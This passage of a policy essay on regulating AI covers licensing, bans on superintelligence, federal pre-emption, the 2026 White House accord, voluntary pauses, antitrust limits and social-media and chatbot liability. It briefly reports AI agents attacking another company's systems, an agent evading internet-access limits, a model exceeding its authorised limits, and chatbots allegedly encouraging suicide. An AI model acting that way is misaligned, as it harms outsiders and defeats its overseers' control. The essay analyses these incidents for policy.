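Arbel and colleagues want regulation to cover training because serious mistakes can happen there. In one OpenAI experiment, a coding error reversed the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the worst text it could. The model produced only offensive text, but they think such an event should count as a major accident. They also argue that nobody can foresee or police every use of a general-purpose model, so a review of each new system may catch dangers that a list of forbidden uses would miss.

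Such a licence could be modelled on those for medicines or nuclear plants. A drug company tests a new medicine on a small group of people and then on larger ones, and officials compare the benefits with the side effects. This resembles the two-stage rule and would suit AI harms that grow with use. A nuclear regulator can't test a plant by letting it melt down, so it asks engineers to show in advance how the plant would cope with each fault. That would suit catastrophic risk better, but it requires engineers who understand why their system is safe. As Weil argues, nobody yet has that understanding of very capable AI. A regulator that applied the nuclear standard strictly might not approve any frontier model.

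Kovac concedes that regulators may know too little about the risk, or about the cost of reducing it, to set efficient rules. A licence partly solves this problem because the developer must supply evidence to get approval. But the developer chooses what to reveal. In an earlier draft of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) describe a model by Callander and Li (2024) in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. In that model, more competition between firms makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them and makes the regulator less likely to approve beneficial products. An AI regulator would therefore need its own testers, access to developers' AI systems and penalties for hiding results.

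A licensing law also has to specify which systems need a licence. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, more efficient training will let developers build dangerous models that fall below it, while some harmless models may exceed it. The legislature could let the agency change the threshold each year and require a licence for any smaller model that showed a dangerous ability in tests. Developers would be less certain of their obligations, but the law would be less likely to become outdated.

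### Prohibition until conditions are met

Arbel and colleagues think a few AI practices are well suited to strict precautions or prohibition, though they do not want to ban AI research. These practices include building AI that repeatedly improves itself, rewrites its own source code, acts with a high degree of autonomy, or controls a wide range of physical tools. In 2024 they believed nobody had yet deployed such systems in full form. Companies have since begun to sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a ban on "highly autonomous" AI would now need a narrow definition to avoid covering ordinary products.

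The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a broader ban, on the development of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

A statute would have to settle several things that this statement leaves open, including exactly what to forbid. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a ban on superintelligence itself might take effect too late. Legislators would probably have to ban the steps that seem to lead to it, such as very large training runs or work on self-improving systems, which would also prohibit some projects that would never have become dangerous.

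The statute would also have to specify who determines whether scientists agree. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the Turing Award, dismiss such fears as overblown. If a few prominent dissenters could prevent agreement, the ban might never end. A legislature could avoid this by appointing a scientific panel, setting the majority the panel needs to declare agreement, and voting every few years on whether to renew the ban.

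Penalties would have to be severe, because a company that expected to earn $50bn from a banned system might treat a $1bn fine as a business expense. Courts would need the power to stop a training run, and legislators might also want prison sentences for executives who ignored a court order.

Such a ban would be easier to enforce than alcohol prohibition was, so prohibition's failure is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. Anyone with sugar and yeast can make alcohol at home, whereas the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips in a few places that inspectors can find. Enforcement will become harder if developers learn to train equally capable systems with much less hardware. A national ban also would not reach foreign developers.

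### Regulatory capture and the cost of delay

The proposals give power to different people and require different evidence.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A regulator | Expected harm, then test results | A limit on users, or an order to withdraw |
| Avi-Yonah | Governments where the users live | Performance on indices of harm | A higher tax |
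| Kovac | A specialised safety regulator | Whether the developer meets safety standards | Exclusion from the activity |
| Arbel and colleagues | A licensing authority | The developer's case on safety, accuracy, fairness and other points | Refusal of a licence |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Not specified | Scientific agreement and public support | Not specified |

Large companies may try to influence whoever makes these decisions. They may welcome a licence, because it can keep out competitors. An application that cost $50m would barely affect a company with $20bn, but it might deter a new rival. Taxes are open to lobbying too. Avi-Yonah estimates that the US tax code would need only about 150 of its 5,000 or so pages to raise revenue and redistribute it. Most of the rest encourages or discourages particular activities, and companies can lobby over each of those provisions.

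Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring licences only for the most capable models, which small companies can rarely afford to train anyway. They can also make the agency publish its evidence, and they can keep liability in place so that victims can still sue if an agency captured by industry approves a dangerous system.

Kovac acknowledges that strict rules could delay AI and sacrifice enormous benefits. Arbel and colleagues reply that a licence is not a complete ban, and that the state could relax it in an emergency, for example if AI could help stop a deadly pandemic. They would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach close to the precautionary principle. Extinction is irreversible, whereas later generations can speed up development if the danger turns out to be small.

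This argument is strong for delaying a system that might end humanity, but much weaker for one that can only make ordinary mistakes, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. A later generation's ability to speed up does not help a patient who dies while an agency reviews the program. Legislators who accept both points would reserve long reviews for models that might cause a catastrophe and let other products reach the public quickly, with liability for the harm they do.

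## Relying on existing law and voluntary restraint

Some people oppose new legislation on AI. They think courts and prosecutors can deal with most harm from AI under existing laws, and that companies, engineers and standards bodies can handle the rest through voluntary rules. This view is influential in the United States, where the Trump administration has resisted most new regulation of AI.

### The case against new rules

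Fraud is illegal whether the false statement comes from a person or a chatbot, and a company that carelessly injures someone owes damages whatever tool it used. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until January 2025, saying "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Khan is a prominent critic of large technology companies, so the view that existing law covers much of AI extends beyond their allies. The Justice Department took a similar position on 3 December 2026. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the department will prosecute AI-related crimes under current law but will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

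Criminal law leaves a gap because it usually requires intent. The main federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test that its developer believed was isolated, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the break-in. The victim could still sue, but would normally have to prove that the developer was careless.

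Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a broader case against new rules. His default is permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop AI without asking an authority first, rather than the precautionary principle. He thinks people overlook the downsides of blocking new technology, which include higher prices, fewer jobs and lost chances to learn by trial and error. He cites a history's claim that regulation slowed learning in American nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Nuclear power's good safety record is consistent with this claim, since a very safe industry can still be smaller and more expensive than it needed to be.

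AI can also benefit outsiders, so a rule that blocks a release may deprive them of benefits that outweigh the harm it prevents. Thierer argues that sweeping controls could even create existential risks by denying people technology that would protect them from other dangers. Regulators should count such benefits.

Thierer would rely heavily on soft law, meaning rules, norms and agreements that have no legal force. A professional body could publish a code for testing models, for example, and revise it within weeks of discovering a new danger, while a legislature might take years. A statute written for today's chatbots could also remain in force long after developers had moved on to other systems.

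Thierer accepts that a few uses of AI may need precautionary rules, such as widespread automated policing with facial recognition, but it is unclear why a model that might cause a catastrophe should not need them too. He answers mainly that bans and pauses are futile because many countries would refuse to give up a capability that their adversaries were developing. This is a good argument against a worldwide ban but a much weaker one against a national law that requires safety tests or incident reports, since a country can pass such a law without giving up the technology. He also assumes, in appealing to trial and error, that people will survive the errors.

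Critics also worry that regulation protects the largest companies from competition. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, accused AI companies in September 2026 of "asking for barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's established companies. As with licences, exempting smaller developers would limit the problem. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the rules Anthropic favours would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research.

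### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Much of the American argument is about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Without it, a company that serves the whole country may have to follow fifty sets of rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate on 1 December 2026 in which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Schruers thinks such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most. His association has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends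 on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued in the same debate that states had to act because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which makes sense because a single state has little reason to consider harm to the other 49. But he called three years "a lifetime in AI" and opposed a plan to suspend some state rules for that long.

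By early December 2026, Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a larger bill. The administration then tried other methods, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarises. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has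 the power to pre-empt state law.

The administration may have achieved more through pressure than through legal argument. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's own bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, and it died there. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the act. Either state might have done the same without federal pressure.

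Congress has considered several bills that combine pre-emption with new federal duties. A June draft by the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposes pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

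Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave general law in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the federal rules into a floor. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could shorten the deadline to 3 days but could not extend it to 30. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the change. A floor would protect the strictest state laws, but it would not give companies the single national standard that Schruers wants.

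### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the President and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.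 The companies also agree to meet to establish safety standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. A company that dismissed its auditor would not break any law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The four commitments also don't define how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop training it or withhold it.

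The accord could still matter in court. The Justice Department's December guidance cites it on the need for rigorous internal controls, so prosecutors might be less lenient with a company that ignored its own promises. A jury could also treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, as with other voluntary safety standards. And if a company falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. All of these consequences would come after a company broke its promise, and mostly after someone was harmed. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

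### Whether developers restrain themselves

Supporters of voluntary restraint can point to several occasions in 2026 when developers held back. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*, which it published in September. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September.

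In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. It promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

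Companies have also offered to let outsiders monitor them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to the access its employees have. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the proposal sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change its conduct, while a company can ask an evaluator it invited to leave.

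The shelved release is probably the best evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But a model that exceeds its instructions could also damage the businesses that pay for it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks companies already have their own reasons to make AI safe. He is right about dangers that would drive customers away, but the incentive is much weaker for harm to outsiders.

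These episodes show that a leading developer can stop work voluntarily, even when it has close rivals. They are weak evidence of whether a developer would do so under stronger competition, such as when a rival was about to overtake it. The pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, and most came after embarrassing incidents, when the public was already alarmed.

Anthropic's safety policy suggests that stronger competition would weaken voluntary restraint. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company did pause some of its training six months later, so the change did not end all restraint. But Anthropic had been free to drop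 the old pledge whenever it wanted, and no outsider could have enforced it in court.

The companies have asked for more than voluntary restraint. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Amodei proposed in his essay that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development, and that governments later join in a global agreement. By November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts reports that the bill would require safety tests, incident reports and regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only through a federal court, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

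These requests could be an admission that companies can't restrain themselves on their own. They could also be an attempt to replace stricter state rules with mild federal ones, since Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. Both may be true, because a company can sincerely want its rivals to slow down and also want to write the rules itself.

### An illustration: pausing alone

Suppose two rival developers each plan an early release like the one described at the start. Each could halve the risk by pausing for a month to improve its safeguards. Like the $150m test, the pause would reduce expected harm to society by $2.5bn but reduce the developer's expected damages by only $100m. If both pause, each loses $50m from delayed sales. If only one pauses, it loses $1bn because many of its customers switch to its rival, which gains $950m.

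The table shows one developer's net gain or loss, compared with what happens if neither pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +$50m | −$900m |
| Developer continues | +$950m | $0 |

The developer is better off continuing whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both continue, even though if both paused, each would gain $50m and society would avoid $5bn in expected harm. This is a small version of the race that Critch and Krueger describe.

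The result depends on how easily customers switch. If pausing alone cost only $80m and the rival gained only $30m, each developer would pause whatever the other did. This may explain why developers could afford the pauses of 2026, since a leading company probably loses few customers during a delay of a few weeks. A year-long pause would be much harder to afford.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

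The developers could escape this problem with a binding agreement to pause together, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

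A company may slow down on its own, but Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among rivals to do so could look like a limit on output. If a court applied the per se rule, a safety justification probably wouldn't be a valid defense. The firm thinks companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but this would leave out the joint pause that the developers in the table need.

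The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition at all.

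European law may be no more lenient. Loupia mentions a precedent from 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over how thoroughly their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. That agreement left the air dirtier than it could have been, whereas an AI pause is meant to protect the public. But both restrict technical development, and a regulator might doubt AI companies' stated motives.

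Sharing information is less risky. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning probably covers warnings about a model's weaknesses. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant conversations about known dangers and Amodei meant agreements about how fast to build.

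Regulators have offered meetings and possibly new guidance, but no exemption. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said on 17 September that the administration might update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that no company had yet asked to meet him. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

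Only Congress can create such an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to create one. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One of them said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

Guidance would give companies limited assurance, because it describes only how an agency intends to enforce the law. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department plans to challenge a proposed agreement. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

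Neither guidance nor a letter would stop private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit alleging that four developers coordinated to slow AI development. The suit was reported on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, because companies do not break Section 1 merely by behaving alike. But the threat of such suits gives cautious companies a reason not to discuss a joint pause.

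Existing law therefore discourages the kind of voluntary restraint that would be most useful when competition is strong. A statute requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the law without needing an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts opposed an antitrust exemption for much the same reason, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public and that the best policy is to regulate AI before it does harm.

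## Whether binding rules have reduced platform harms

No AI catastrophe has happened, so legislatures cannot check AI safety laws against past ones. Social media is the closest available test. For more than a decade, its algorithms have influenced what billions of people see, and American courts and European regulators have tried to make the companies pay for the resulting harms.

### Who bears the cost of an engaging feed

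Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Each uses a ranking algorithm, which predicts what a user will watch, click or share and puts it at the top of the feed. The company earns the revenue but doesn't pay for a teenager's lost sleep, or for the damage from a rumour that spreads because it makes people angry. Chatbot developers may face a similar temptation, since flattering a lonely user may keep him subscribed.

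*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose to the chronological ones.

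Some of the harm falls on users, who have accepted the company's terms and can close their accounts. An adult who regrets scrolling past midnight has mostly harmed himself, which is not strictly an externality. That argument is much weaker for a child who joined at nine, and it does not apply to outsiders, such as a school that has to hire counsellors or a voter whose neighbours believe a false rumour.

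Users may be less free to leave social media apps than they seem. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they left alone, but they would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, for other students to leave along with them. Apparently many students use the apps partly because being the only one absent is worse. Each user therefore slightly harms anyone who would rather stay away, and no individual can avoid that harm by quitting.

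### How large the harm is

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomly assigned 1,661 willing users to leave or stay. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

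Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found an effect of similar size in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges with and without it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However, Facebook had no ranked news feed when it reached most of these colleges. The harm probably came from students comparing themselves with one another, so a law aimed only at algorithms might not prevent it.

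Changing the algorithm has had less consistent effects. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Randomly chosen users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the apps and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

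This is good evidence that a ranked feed does not quickly change an individual's politics, but weaker evidence about its effect on public debate. The users' friends, newspapers and politicians were still subject to the old algorithm, so the experiment could not measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Critics also pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have left less misinformation than usual in the ordinary feed.

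A narrower change had a measurable effect. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* reports that people's feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to show whether this small shift would last or grow.

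For teenagers, whose cases dominate the litigation, large surveys find that digital technology has little average effect on well-being. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Survey data like these can't separate cause from effect, and the study groups social media with television and games.

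A tiny average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose, using invented figures, that social media lowers well-being by one standard deviation in one of every 100 teenagers and does nothing to the other 99. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, which most studies would miss. But in a country with 20 million teenagers, 200,000 would be badly hurt. A jury verdict for one injured user is therefore consistent with a survey that finds almost no average effect. But such surveys make it harder to say how much the companies should pay in total.

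### Section 230 and claims about design

For most of social media's history, American law generally did not hold platforms liable for these harms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Without it, a platform could face a lawsuit over every defamatory comment. But judges have read it broadly enough to also protect a platform's choice of what to recommend.

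Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes how federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what they recommend. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a man killed in a mass shooting argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the gunman. The Fourth Circuit accepted that Facebook directs harmful content to receptive users for profit, but held that Section 230 barred the claim and that only Congress could change this. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died attempting a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that such a recommendation could be the company's own conduct, which Section 230 does not protect.

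Lawyers for young users have mostly avoided the problem by suing over the product's design. They object to infinite scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications, which the company builds and which would be there whatever users posted. Meta replies that these features can't addict anyone without content. It argued that the first plaintiff to win at trial was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Design and content can't be fully separated, since autoplay would be harmless if the next video were dull. But a company can remove autoplay without censoring anyone, so holding it liable for the feature need not make it responsible for everything users say.

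In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 federal lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 defeats them. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court considered Section 230 a possible defence to liability but not an immunity from being sued, so Meta's appeal was premature. A company with only a defence may have to hand over internal documents and send its executives to testify, whereas immunity would let it end the case at the start.

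### The 2026 trials and settlements

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict on an individual's claim that social media had harmed her. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had led to depression and body dysmorphia. As Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, jurors decided that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of it. They awarded $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, and Meta owed 70% of the total.

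Meta's $4.2m share equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, which *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives as $200.97bn. One verdict that size would not change the company's behaviour. But young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts alone, and if all of them ended the same way, Meta would owe about $13.9bn. Many of the other plaintiffs may have weaker evidence, but even a modest chance of losing most of the cases gives Meta a reason to settle.

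The table shows the main outcomes by early December 2026, drawn largely from Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) and Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*.

| Case | Alleged harm | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Los Angeles trial | Addiction and mental illness in one user | $6m verdict against Meta and Google | Both companies have appealed |
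| Second Los Angeles trial | Addiction and mental illness in two users | Confidential settlements | More test trials are due in March 2027 |
| Most US states against Meta | Addictive design and misleading statements about safety | Settlement of $12.2bn over ten years, or $17.1bn if rivals join | Meta must change its apps |
| New Mexico against Meta, first case | Sexual exploitation of young users | $942m | Meta says it will appeal |
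| New Mexico against Meta, second case | Misleading statements about data privacy | $25bn in penalties | Meta says it will appeal |
| A Kentucky school district | The cost of dealing with students' problems | $27m in settlements | The trial did not take place |

These sums have little to do with the size of each harm. The penalty for misleading one state's consumers about privacy is larger than the settlement over teenagers' mental health in most of the country. Nobody seems to have calculated what the harms cost, so how much of that cost these payments internalise is unknown. Even $17.1bn spread over ten years averages less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue.

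The settlement's design rules will probably matter more than the money. Under the terms described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Guess and colleagues' results suggest this feed will reduce the time people spend on the apps but may show them more unreliable posts.

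Meta also has to accept an independent auditor. Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor can report concerns directly to the attorneys general. These terms make the audit stronger than the voluntary one in the White House accord.

If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, its night block expands to 10pm to 7am, and its payments rise. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the rising payments as a way to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if its rivals stay out. This structure addresses the problem of one company pausing alone, because Meta has to accept the stricter terms only if its rivals accept similar ones.

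It is too early to say whether the new rules have made teenagers healthier. The case also left the law unsettled. The judgment includes no admission of wrongdoing, sets no standard of care, and leaves individual and school claims open. Other defendants have also avoided verdicts. Snap settled with two teenagers on the Monday before opening statements in November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a campaigner who believes the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. Settlements compensate plaintiffs but can also keep such evidence from parents and legislators.

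Non-users have had less success than users in suing platforms. More than 1,000 school districts have sued for the cost of dealing with students' anxiety and self-harm, and the Kentucky settlement shows that a company may pay to avoid a trial. But in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The daughter in *M.P. v. Meta* also lost. Damage to public debate has no obvious plaintiff. American liability law has therefore worked best for people with a direct relationship to the company, whose injuries least resemble an externality.

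A legislature can protect people whether or not they could sue. California's AB 1709, signed in September 2026, restricts features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay for users under 16. Meta, Google and TikTok have asked a federal court to block it. Katzenberger and Mak report in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law* that the companies argue the law breaches Section 230 and the First Amendment because arranging posts is an editorial decision. If the companies win, states will find it hard to regulate a feed before it does harm, even though juries can punish companies for its design afterwards.

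### Lawsuits over chatbots

A chatbot generates its own replies, so its developer has a weaker claim than a social media company that it only passes on other people's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

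The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed those rulings. Character Technologies had already stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to that change, though regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI attributes his death at least partly to misuse of the product and to uses the company could not foresee. That defence seems hard to sustain for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal. But the parents would still have to prove that a safer design would probably have saved him. OpenAI introduced parental controls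 about a month after they sued.

Several newer suits allege harm to people other than the chatbot's user. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 claims that ChatGPT failed to recognise the danger in the accused gunman's messages. In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Because the people allegedly harmed were not the users in these conversations, OpenAI can't argue that they accepted its terms of use or misused its product. The claims are unproven, and no chatbot case of this kind appears to have reached a verdict. The outcomes of these suits will show whether liability for AI can protect people who never chose to use it, which liability for social media has mostly failed to do.

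### The Digital Services Act

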